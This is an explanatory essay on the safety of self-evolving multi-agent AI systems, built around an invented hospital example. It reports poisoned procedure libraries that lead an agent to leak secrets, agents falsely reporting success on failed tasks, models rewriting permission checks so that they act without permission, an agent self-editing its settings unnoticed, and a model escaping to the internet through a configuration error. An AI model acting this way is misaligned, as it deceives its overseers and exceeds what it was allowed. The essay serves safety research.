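# Keeping collective AI systems safe while they go on learning

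## What open-ended collective AI systems are and why a safety check expires

An open-ended collective AI system is a group of AI agents that influence one another and keep producing behaviour new to the people watching them. An agent is an AI model, today almost always a large language model, that uses tools to work on a task over many steps. Developers use agents to write software, run experiments and manage email, and some let the agents rewrite their own notes and procedures as they work. Safety testing mostly happens at one moment, on one version of the system, and the version running a month later may be different.

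*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems built from many agents, describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves relevant notes from its memory, reasons about both, plans, picks an action and carries it out with a tool such as a search engine or a database command. It then records what happened in its memory, so it starts its second task slightly different from how it started its first.

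A collective is a group of agents that influence one another through messages, shared memory, shared tools or shared training data. Ten copies of a model form a collective if they write to one notebook, but not if they answer ten different customers and never exchange anything. Developers build collectives because a long task needs more skills than fit comfortably into one agent's instructions. The drawback, according to Qi and colleagues, is that one agent's invented fact or misrouted message becomes another agent's input, and after enough rounds it is hard to find where the fault began.

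In an invented example, a hospital has 100 agents that maintain its booking software. They share a written library of procedures (how to merge two records for the same patient, how to free a slot when a doctor is ill), and together they propose 2,000 changes to it a week. The hospital wants the agents to ask a person before they delete a booking. This is a safety property, meaning a statement about behaviour that should stay true as the system changes. The engineers tested it thoroughly before launch, and the agents asked every time.

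### Where a collective can change

Researchers call agents that update themselves from experience "self-evolving", but surveys divide the changing parts in slightly different ways. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists four: the model, its context (instructions and memory together), its tools, and the architecture that connects agents. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) lists six, separating instructions from memory and workflows from communication between agents. For a collective like the hospital's, it is convenient to distinguish five: model weights, written memory, instructions and settings, tools, and membership or division of labour. Instructions are separate from memory because an operator usually writes the instructions, while the agents write the memory. Keeping such things apart is also useful in practice because, according to *From Model Scaling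 to System Scaling* (2026), when memory, skills, preferences and guardrails share one undifferentiated store, an update to one can silently rewrite another.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and further training changes them. If the hospital retrained its agents each month on records of their fastest successful work, their habit of stopping to ask could weaken, because asking is slow. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested scored lower on safety after training on data it had generated itself.

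Most of the hospital's weekly changes go into written memory and leave the model's weights unchanged. Shao and colleagues tested that case separately. They had a coding agent work through a set of software problems for three rounds and save strategies from its attempts as notes. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without the notes and 54.4% with them, although the underlying model was the same. A safety check of the model alone would have missed this drop.

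*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the hospital's library. After every task, the researchers wiped the files and the conversation and kept only a library of saved procedures. Each run of 21 tasks alternated harmful tasks with related harmless ones and ended with three harmless tasks in a fresh session. In the paper's example, a user asks for a script that sends local settings files to a team address, and asks the agent to save it as standard practice. Many tasks later, someone requests only the standard scripts for a fresh copy of a project, and the agent installs one that sends a file of secrets to that outside address. Agents wrote unsafe procedures under all 21 pairings of agent and learning method tested, and in 15 of them the harm reached the fresh session. The library alone was enough to carry the harm between tasks, since nothing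 else was kept. An attacker supplied the harmful tasks, so the experiment is not evidence that a library becomes unsafe on its own.

Instructions and settings are the standing text and switches that an operator gives the agents. The hospital's rule about deletions probably sits here, and a rule of this kind can vanish without anyone removing it. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), which argues for settling safety before deployment, relays a report about an agent that ran on OpenClaw, a widely used agent program, and managed a real email inbox. Its user had told it to confirm before acting. When the conversation outgrew the model's working memory, the program condensed it and left out that instruction, and the agent began to delete mail. The user could not stop it remotely. In another report, an OpenClaw agent set up a nightly job that added new behavioural instructions to its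 own settings file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Both accounts are second-hand but plausible. Developers can also deliberately confine change to instructions and settings. In *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), only named blocks of instructions can be edited, while weights and program code stay fixed, and each edit is checked for safety and usefulness before it takes effect.

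The tools a collective uses can change without any action by its members. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built small calendar, task-list and mail services and changed one detail of each without announcing it. In one case, an agent schedules a meeting and correctly lists the participants in a field named "attendees". The service then renames the field "guests". The tool description supplied with the next request lists "guests", but the agent still writes "attendees". The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that all is well.

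How much this matters depends on what information the agent has. When the documentation gave a value's range but not its meaning, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with up-to-date experience in 100%, and agents whose experience predated the change in 23%. Even with complete documentation, experienced agents failed on most tasks after a change, and they reported success in 347 of 348 failed runs. This is awkward for anyone who inspects such systems, because the memory was accurate when the agent wrote it and the tool works as its makers intend. Each would pass an inspection, since the fault arises only when the two are combined. In the hospital, a software update might make a "cancel" command erase a booking that it used to hide, while an old procedure in the library, sound when it was written, still lists cancelling as needing no approval.

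The remaining place is membership and division of labour, meaning which agents belong to the collective and what each one does. Shao and colleagues used a search program to rearrange the steps by which a model answers coding requests, and kept the arrangement that scored best. The search began with a single step, in which the model writes an answer, and ended with three independent attempts and a step that chooses among them. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The choosing step tended to favour the more detailed answer, and working malicious code is more detailed than a mock-up. The starting figure was already poor and the model, Qwen2.5-72B, is old by now, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current systems, but the mechanism could. If the hospital gave one agent the job of asking for permission and another the job of deleting, the second might take any message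 from the first as proof that a person had agreed.

Behaviour comes out of all five places at once, and this is why a check on one of them gives so little assurance about the rest. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, write the agent at step $t$ as a bundle,

$$\text{agent}_t = (\text{weights}_t,\ \text{memory}_t,\ \text{tools}_t,\ \text{workflow}_t),$$

in which memory takes in the rest of the agent's context, tools take in its saved skills, and workflow takes in the way work passes from agent to agent. (Instructions, split off from context, make the fifth entry.) A test examines the bundle as it stands on the day. Replace any entry and the result is a new bundle that nobody has tested. With only ten versions of each of the five entries there would be 100,000 bundles.

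Content can also gain more influence over what agents do as it moves from one place to another. Chen and colleagues point out that the same text can be harmless as a passing remark, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once it becomes a rule in a workflow. Suppose a receptionist tells an agent that duplicate bookings in the eye clinic can be deleted. That is fine for one conversation. But if the remark is saved in the library without the words "in the eye clinic", it covers every department, and if an agent later builds it into a clean-up tool, the tool deletes bookings without any agent reading the remark again. Chen and colleagues propose separate permissions for storing something and for acting on it.

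Some checks can carry over as the agents change. If the booking database blocks every deletion that lacks a person's signature, the block still works when the agents get new weights, new notes or new colleagues, as long as the database and the way of signing stay the same. Engineers can add a good deal of safety this way, but they then depend on the database and the signing method and have to keep monitoring both. A signature requirement also can't ensure many of the things a hospital might want from its agents, such as being tactful with patients or noticing when a request looks odd.

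### A definition of open-endedness

The usual definition of an open-ended system comes from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. They call a system open-ended for a given observer when the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Novel means that the products keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stopped learning at some date, so software that changes all the time without surprising anybody does not qualify. Learnable means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts better. Their example is a system that designs aircraft. It is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering, who finds the designs both new and instructive. It is not open-ended for a mouse, which could find the designs novel but would learn nothing from them, or for a superintelligent alien, which could understand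 every design but would find none of them new.

In symbols, let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting the product of time $T$ after seeing everything up to time $t$, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Whatever the date at which learning stopped, and however far ahead one looks, something harder to predict lies further on. Learnability is the condition

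$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A longer history always makes for a smaller error.

A simple example illustrates the two conditions, novelty and learnability. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one each week on the toss of a coin. An observer who last looked in week 10 can do no better than guess the week-10 value. The average squared error of that guess grows by one every week, from 5 in week 15 to 40 in week 50, so novelty holds. An observer who kept looking until week 45 has an average squared error of only 5 in week 50, so learnability holds too. Hughes and colleagues give two cases that each fail one condition. A television showing pure static stops being novel once the observer has learned what static is like. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel, but the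 old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it isn't learnable.

The coin-toss case is a slight problem for the definition, because nobody would call a wandering number creative. The formula measures surprise and the value of paying attention, but not whether the result is worthwhile. The observer decides that by choosing what counts as an error.

Read literally, the formula also requires an endless sequence, which no real system produces, so Hughes and colleagues allow a time horizon. They judge AdA, an agent that learned increasingly varied games in a simulated world, to be open-ended for about a month of training, after which the novelty levelled off. A language model trained once on a fixed body of text does not qualify, since a patient observer could in principle learn everything about that text. They concede that this argument weakens when developers retrain a model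 on data from its own interactions, or when new material keeps entering its context. A shared library that agents both read and rewrite is one such case. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, and place agents with lasting memory partway along a spectrum from static to open-ended. The hospital's collective belongs somewhere on that spectrum. An engineer who last read the library in January would struggle to predict its contents in June, but one who had kept reading would do better.

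### Safety as a property over time

Sheth and colleagues take over this observer and add harm. Let $M_t$ be what the observer knows at time $t$, having watched the system so far, and let $h(A_{t'})$ be the harm that a future output $A_{t'}$ would do. The estimated risk of the output is its expected harm given present knowledge:

$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t].$$

The output is acceptably safe if this number is no greater than some threshold $\epsilon$. A safety certificate fails over time when

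$$\exists\, t<t'<t^*:\ R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon.$$

Both estimates carry the same subscript $t$, so the formula describes an engineer for whom, on the same day and with the same knowledge, the nearer output passes and the further one does not. The difference does not come from the engineer learning more over time.

To illustrate with invented numbers for the hospital, suppose harm is the number of patients who arrive to find their appointment gone, and the threshold for expected harm is one. On Monday the engineers judge that this week's version of the library has a 0.1% chance of containing a procedure that would wipe a clinic's 200 bookings without asking anyone. The expected harm is 0.2 patients, so the version passes. They know far less about the version that will be running in six months, after another 52,000 proposed changes, and they put its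 chance at 2%. The expected harm is 4 patients, so that version fails. Both calculations are correct, but the first applies only to this week's version, and it would be a mistake to still cite it in six months.

Novelty alone does not make a safety check expire; some of the unforeseen outputs must also be harmful. The wandering number in the toy case grows steadily less predictable but never causes harm. Sheth and colleagues similarly concede that novelty and learnability are not enough to show that alignment, the fit between a system's behaviour and human values, decays over time. That also requires an assumption about what people value. In a hospital, where the software can delete things, it is a modest assumption that some unforeseen outputs will be harmful. Expiry also need not be permanent. By June the engineers will have a new state of knowledge, and if they have kept up with the library,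 their estimate for that month's version may well fall below the threshold again.

A safety check can also expire because the system's surroundings have changed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a case with programs that must check permission before each protected action. The initial program looked up the permission every time. Language models then revised it over four generations, sometimes to make it cheaper to run, and every revision had to pass the full set of safety tests. One natural way to save money is to remember a permission and look it up again only when the user's access token changes version, and this passes every test. The experimenters then introduced a rule under which permission could depend on a grant held elsewhere, so someone could revoke permission without the token changing.

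Of the 24 programs that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had revised, 22 now acted without permission. Those revised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, while those revised by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct. The unrevised original was correct in every case because it still did work that had looked redundant. Zhang and colleagues chose a rule that a program relying on a remembered permission was bound to miss, so the 22 out of 24 is little guide to how often such failures happen in practice. But the experiment convincingly shows that a program can pass a complete and honest set of tests and still become unsafe with no change to its code.

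Old test results also caused problems in a further experiment with 48 runs, in which the system kept an archive of past programs and chose among them by recorded score. In 22 runs it kept choosing an unsafe program, although the archive always contained a correct one. When the experimenters refreshed the scores under the new rule, all 48 runs settled on programs that were correct by the original tests, but 3 of the 48 still proved unsafe on newly written tests. A similar shortcut can arise in the hospital. An agent notices that staff always approve the deletion of duplicate bookings, and writes a procedure that asks once and remembers the answer for the day. The engineers test it, and no patient loses anything. Some months later the hospital starts to use double bookings on purpose, to hold a place for an interpreter, so the procedure could now delete bookings that are needed.

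People who want to keep such systems safe hold five broad views. One group wants the safety problems settled before deployment, a second wants the collective's learning to include correction from outside, and a third would have agents governed by shared rules and by one another. A fourth hopes that agents can learn to care, in one of several senses, and a fifth would keep each system small, local and answerable to the community it serves. They disagree on four questions: whether safety declines when a collective learns from itself, whether safe agents make a safe collective, whether overseers can keep up with a system that keeps changing, and whether concern for people would last when agents compete.

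## The view that safety must come before deployment

In a 2026 paper at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, Sheth and colleagues argue that developers should deal with the dangers of open-ended agents before deploying them. Developers usually test a system, release it and repair what goes wrong. This works if they can foresee most faults, trace the rest to a cause, and rely on earlier corrections to keep working. All three conditions are less likely to hold for an open-ended system. Starting early is also more practical, because logs, permissions and limits on change are far easier to build in at the beginning than to add once, for example, a hospital depends on the system.

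### Creativity against control

The idea predates agents built on language models and goes back to *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, in which Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) drew on artificial life, a field that studies simulated evolution. They asked whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its products are safe, and how much less creative the constraint would make the search. In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses a goal, such as sorting images accurately, and trains directly towards it. The designer of an open-ended search instead sets up conditions and hopes that something useful emerges. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this to regulating an economy.

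They distinguish three things that can differ from one another. In the hospital from the previous section, the ideal objective is good service that harms nobody. The explicit incentive is what the system actually rewards, perhaps procedures that close requests quickly. The agents' own incentives are what they come to pursue as a result, perhaps avoiding steps that require waiting for a person. Biological evolution is their main example. It rewarded survival and reproduction and so produced hunger, which now leads many people in rich countries to overeat.

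But Ecoffet and colleagues do not think every such gap is bad. People can question their inborn desires, and much of what they value, such as love and justice, would disappear if they cared only about reproducing. Controls that held agents strictly to their incentives might therefore remove some of what makes open-ended search worth running. They imagine a dangerous society that shares all research freely, including research on weapons, and another that makes little progress because a central agency decides what scientists study and whom they tell. They do not claim to know the best arrangement in between. Their evidence from biology is also mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for.

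One of their assumptions is out of date. In 2020, open-ended search was too expensive to run in the real world, so they expected developers to run it in simulation and then transfer the results, which would have left a natural point for inspection. Agents that rewrite their own procedures while handling real email have no such point unless a developer creates one, and this strengthens the case for a deliberate check.

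### Four risks for a collective

Of the seven risks that Sheth and colleagues list, four matter most for collectives: unpredictability, guidance that goes stale, shifting alignment and lost traceability.

Novel behaviour is unpredictable almost by definition. When a system pursues a fixed reward, an observer can expect behaviour that earns a high reward. A fully open-ended system has no fixed reward on which to base such predictions, and some designs deliberately favour whatever differs from the past. This argument applies less strongly to the hospital's agents, because they have a job to do. Nobody can list every failure of an unpredictable system in advance, but measures such as the database's signature requirement can still limit some of the damage.

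Guidance becomes outdated when agents gain abilities its author did not anticipate. Suppose that in January the rule "ask before deleting a booking" covers every way the agents could lose a booking. In April they learn to merge patient records, and a bad merge can hide a patient's bookings without deleting anything. The agents still obey the rule, but it no longer protects patients as well.

An open-ended system's alignment can shift because nobody writes its values down as a single objective. Its values depend on what the process happens to keep and, in a collective, on how agents interact. Sheth and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour can emerge from agents whose individual incentives are harmless, though they report no experiment on how common this is. In the hospital, one agent might move patients into earlier slots as these become free, while another cancels appointments that patients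 don't confirm within a day. Each is useful alone, but together they could cancel the appointments of patients who never noticed the move.

Traceability is difficult because small early differences can grow. An investigator would normally change one thing, run the system again and compare. In a collective, the second run may diverge for unrelated reasons, so comparing the two reveals little about the cause. To measure this problem, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed running a system for a while, splitting it into identical copies, giving each copy different random events and seeing how far they drift apart. If 50 copies of the hospital's library all kept the rule on deletions for six months, the engineers could worry less about chance. Good records can't make a run repeatable, but they would help by showing which agent wrote a procedure and what it had read beforehand.

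### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues also claim that no open-ended system can maximise speed, novelty and safety together. Speed is how fast the system produces new things, novelty is how original those things are, and safety is keeping to constraints and avoiding harm. They say that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", and they call the trade-off structural.

The paper asserts this without giving premises from which it would follow. It offers a diagram of a triangle and one example, the agent program OpenClaw, but no way to measure the three quantities. Within 60 days of launch, OpenClaw reportedly had more than 300,000 users, its public registry offered over 5,400 add-on skills, and a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that registry. Without the same count for a registry that grew slowly, these figures cannot show that speed caused the vulnerabilities.

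The strong form is also probably false, because a badly run collective can improve on all three counts at once. For example, it can set its database to block unsigned deletions, then use the time saved on checking to try more ideas. A trade-off appears only when the easy improvements have run out.

A weaker claim does follow if people have to read each change and have limited time. Let $n$ be the number of changes a week, $m$ the average minutes needed to review one, and $H$ the minutes available. The share that people can read is

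$$\text{share read} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{H}{n\,m}\right).$$

More speed raises $n$, and more novelty usually raises $m$. Suppose the hospital's engineers have 40 hours (2,400 minutes) a week for review. If the agents propose 2,000 routine changes that take a minute each, the engineers can read them all. If the proposals become more inventive and take six minutes each, the engineers can read only 400, and the hospital must delay the other 1,600, reject them or let them in unread. But this trade-off comes from a shortage of reviewers, so hiring more of them or giving them better tools would ease it. Sheth and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that, if nobody decides which of the three should give way, systems tend to favour speed or novelty. For a busy hospital, letting changes in unread is the easiest option and can happen without anyone deciding on it.

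### Limits on what may change

Sheth and colleagues suggest several limits, which they present as directions for research. One is to explore only near behaviour known to be safe. Let $S_t$ be the set of behaviours that have passed their checks by time $t$, and let $d(x,s)$ measure how different a new behaviour $x$ is from a known one $s$. The system may try $x$ only if

$$\min_{s\in S_t} d(x,s) \le r,$$

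where $r$ is a chosen radius. If $x$ then passes its own check, it joins the safe set, and the system can explore a little further out next time. Some methods from robotics add a margin of error and allow a trial only if even a pessimistic estimate of its safety is acceptable. Ecoffet and colleagues had already suggested a simple test of this kind, in which a program must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

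This works best when small differences have small effects. A robot arm that moves slightly faster is usually only slightly more dangerous. In text, a small change can have a large effect, as the remark that lost the words "in the eye clinic" illustrates. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk where no formal measure exists, but the limit would then be only as reliable as the model's judgments.

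Another proposal is a budget for how much may change between versions. Sheth and colleagues give no figures, but the hospital could measure each change by the minutes of review it needs: one for a rewording, five for an altered step, and 25 for anything that affects deletion. A week's 2,000 proposals might consist of 1,700 rewordings, 280 altered steps and 20 changes affecting deletion, which would take 3,600 minutes to review. With a weekly budget of 2,400 minutes, a third of that work would have to wait or be dropped.

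The hospital should set this budget for the collective as a whole. If it gave each of the 100 agents 24 minutes instead, several could make small changes to the same procedure, and nobody would review the combined result. It also needs a second limit, because small steps add up. If every weekly step is at most $b$, the distance between the starting version $A_0$ and the version after $n$ weeks can still be as large as

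$$d(A_0,A_n) \le n\,b.$$

After 26 weeks the hospital could have accepted 62,400 minutes' worth of change without exceeding its weekly budget. It might therefore stop all learning when the total since the last full safety test reaches 9,600 minutes, which takes four weeks at the maximum rate, and resume only after a new test. Even then, a budget limits only the pace of change, so a library that becomes slightly less safe each week would stay within it.

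Fixed rules are meant to hold whatever else changes. Some can be technical blocks, while others are written principles that a language model applies to each new case. Sheth and colleagues accept that such rules cannot cover every unsafe behaviour. The hospital's experience with merged records suggests wording the rules in terms of outcomes. The rule "no patient may lose an appointment without a person's approval" would have covered the merge, although it is harder for software to check than a rule about one command.

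Sheth and colleagues would also set stricter limits where failures could be severe or irreversible. They accept more freedom in art and games, and want slower exploration in drug discovery and medical diagnosis. The hospital could apply the same distinction within its own system by letting agents experiment freely with the wording of reminders, but requiring a signature for every deletion and keeping deleted bookings for 30 days. Restoring a booking doesn't help a patient whose appointment has already passed, so the hospital has to consider whether the harm to the patient can be reversed as well as the change to the database.

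### Pauses and safety cases in 2026

OpenAI's handling of its most capable models since the summer of 2026 is the closest practical example of this view. The company already had a rule that models with "High" capability to cause severe harm need adequate safeguards before deployment, and that those with "Critical" capability need them during development as well (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The framework prioritizes harms that would be immediate or impossible to remedy, much as Sheth and colleagues do.

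In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and early tests then suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company paused reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that date, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. It estimated that monitoring alone took roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI has acknowledged that some research continued throughout.

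Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. It separately delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks. That delay is weaker evidence for this view because Anthropic said it decided on it independently of any safety incident, in a statement relayed by InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

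A second interruption at OpenAI followed on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. During the pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company cut off internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found before resuming training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected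 its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

On 28 September, during this second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed it for decisions to develop AI systems as well as to deploy them. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

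Under the proposed guidelines described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. Developers would also have to be able to find every later use of a model that turned out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or grading other models. This requirement would directly help with lost traceability.

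But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They would not apply to the hospital's library, which does all its learning after deployment. A safety case for the hospital would also have to state when it stops being valid, for example when the agents receive a new tool or the library reaches its limit of 9,600 minutes.

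OpenAI has since extended its checks beyond training. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards, and admits that these requirements slow its releases. InfoCom reported that by 1 December OpenAI's leaders were proposing common limits on capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. They did not specify who would enforce the limits. OpenAI also complained that it had paused at a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

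These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop valuable work for safety. They are weaker evidence that developers will act before something goes wrong, since both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents. A company that alone bears the losses from a pause also has a reason to make its next one shorter.

### Objections and replies

Sheth and colleagues answer the objection that open-ended methods make AI safer. Such methods can generate a wide range of attacks on a model, which exposes weaknesses its developers would have missed. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit and recommend using the methods this way, but reply that the same capacity for discovery can also produce failures that are harder to predict. The two positions are compatible, because a developer can run an open-ended search for attacks inside a closed test environment and let out only the list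 of weaknesses it finds. This is much less risky than giving an open-ended collective AI system access to patients' bookings.

Another objection is that limits may be impossible to enforce, or so restrictive that they destroy the benefits and slow useful work. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want broad constraints on development, and that identifying risks early can preserve the benefits and prevent overregulation later. This answers the concern about slowing useful work better than the one about enforcement. A hospital can impose a change budget on its own agents, but it is hard to see who could impose one on hundreds of thousands of people who each run an agent at home, some of whom install add-ons that let the agent rewrite its own settings without asking. Sheth and colleagues call for compulsory audits of sufficiently capable systems, which would reach large operators but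 probably few of these home users.

Testing before deployment may also miss failures that appear only in use. On 20 July OpenAI described a model that kept working for long periods and often looked for ways around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. Tests before deployment had missed some of its failures. OpenAI paused access to the model, later restored it, and argued for deploying in stages and learning from each stage. This is a serious problem for any view that safety work can be finished before deployment.

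"Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents" makes a stronger claim in its title than Sheth and colleagues defend in their replies. In the introduction, they go further than the title and ask developers to address the risks "before further development". But in their reply on enforcement they ask only for early safety analysis, and elsewhere they deny that creativity should be broadly limited until safety is fully understood. Requiring safety before deployment is much more controversial than early analysis, which few people would object to. The paper's arguments support that requirement mainly where failures could be severe or irreversible.

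The title is also hard to take literally because the paper treats safety as a property over time. The paper calls for continuous evaluation and overseers that learn alongside the system, neither of which can be complete on the day of release. By then, the hospital can have the database block, the change budget, the records and a way to stop the agents ready, along with staff whose job is to keep checking.

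## The view that outside correction must be part of the learning process

The second group would let a collective keep learning after release, provided that every round of learning includes information from outside the collective about what people want, such as a person's review of a proposed change or fresh data from human staff. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, argue that agents that learn only from one another's output gradually lose what their original training taught them about human values. They support this with a theorem and experiments. Their practical proposals can be judged separately, since an engineer who doubts the theorem may still want someone outside the collective to check what it learns.

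### One round of learning in the hospital

Suppose one of the hospital's agents proposes a procedure that merges duplicate bookings overnight. The proposal goes to an update gate, a check that a change must pass before the collective may learn from it or keep it. The engineers freeze the proposal so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results. They then test it on a copy of the database, using cases the agents have never seen, because an agent could have written the answers to familiar cases into the procedure. The gate in *HarnessEvolve* (2026) checks for this kind of cheating. An agent other than the one that wrote the change reads it and rejects it if it contains failed test questions with their answers, or too many new worked examples. This gate guards against cheating on tests, so it can still accept an unsafe change that doesn't cheat.

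*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) sets stricter conditions. A change must improve on the current version by a worthwhile margin in at least one respect named in advance. It must not make any protected ability more than slightly worse than it was in a fixed reference version. It must also pass certain checks, such as limits on which tools an agent may use, and no gain elsewhere can make up for failing one. The fixed reference stops small weekly losses from adding up unnoticed, as they could if the hospital compared each version only with the one before.

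If the merging procedure passes, the hospital uses it in one clinic for a week before adding it to the shared library. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping such a library under version control, with the time and author of every change recorded, so that engineers can restore any earlier state. It also recommends rerunning a fixed set of tests periodically and reviewing recent additions if the results get worse. The hospital could stage 1,000 requests that call for a deletion, count how often the agents ask first, and compare the count with January's. If behaviour has moved too far, the engineers carry out a rollback before the next round, returning the system to an earlier saved state that had passed its checks.

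A gate of this kind needs many tests. Lonkar relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average. Suppose the engineers run the old and new versions on the same $n$ cases, and the sample shows no fall in asking. To rule out a true fall larger than $\epsilon$, with a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong, it is enough that

$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

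For a fall of two percentage points and a 5% chance of error, each proposal needs about 15,000 test cases. With 2,000 proposals a week, the hospital would need 30 million cases a week. A sharper statistical method would reduce the number, since failures to ask are rare. The engineers could also test a week's changes as one bundle, but then a single bad procedure would make the whole bundle fail.

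The scoring can also go wrong. A language model that does the scoring may give a better score to a change that makes the agents sound more careful without making them more careful. Lonkar therefore wants a second sample for each proposed change, on which engineers compare the automatic scores with an outside reference, which is a trusted procedure such as judgement by people following an agreed protocol. Lonkar has tested the scheme only in a statistical simulation, so it is still unknown whether it would work for real agents at a tolerable cost.

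### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Wang and colleagues measure drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If $P(x)$ is the probability of behaviour $x$ in the baseline and $Q(x)$ its probability now, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. In the hospital there are two behaviours to count, asking before a deletion and not asking. The baseline asks in 99% of tests. If the current version asks in 95%, the divergence is

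$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.95}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.05}\approx 0.041-0.016=0.025 \text{ nats}.$$

If it asks in only 80%, the divergence is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.80}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}\approx 0.211-0.030=0.181 \text{ nats}.$$

With a rollback threshold of 0.05 nats, the hospital would keep the 95% version and reverse the 80% one. The dividing line is slightly above 92%.

Nats also measure evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks she is equally likely to be testing the baseline or the 95% version. If she is testing the baseline, 100 tests will give her about 2.5 nats of evidence for it on average, which corresponds to odds of 12 to 1. If the alternative were the 80% version instead, she would have about 18 nats, or odds of tens of millions to one.

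KL divergence is an awkward trigger for rollback because it measures how far the agents' behavior has moved from the baseline, but not whether it has improved or worsened. If the agents improve and ask in 99.9% of tests, the divergence is 0.014 nats, more than half the figure for the decline to 95%. If they always ask, it is infinite, because the baseline agents occasionally didn't ask and that outcome now has zero probability. The hospital should therefore check whether asking has gone up or down before it reverses anything.

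The two-way count also misses differences within each category. Wang and colleagues show that sorting behaviour into a few groups cannot raise the divergence, so the true figure is at least 0.181 nats. If the agents still asked in 99% of cases but began wording the question so that busy staff misread it, this measure would stay at zero.

In the theory, $P$ is an ideal distribution of outputs that fully reflects human values. Nobody can write this distribution down or sample from it, so in practice developers have to use a saved version of the system instead, and any fault in that version counts as correct behaviour.

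### Which remedies bring in outside information

Wang and colleagues propose four remedies but test none. The first is a verifier that screens the agents' output before they learn from it. The second is to compare the system periodically with its original version, and partially reset it or roll it back if the difference is too large. The third is to add diversity, either by making the agents' output more random or by mixing in a little outside data. The fourth is to make the agents forget some of what they have accumulated.

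The paper defines a system as isolated if its next state depends only on its present state, and not on any outside standard of safety. This definition helps in comparing the remedies, which differ considerably in what they let in from outside.

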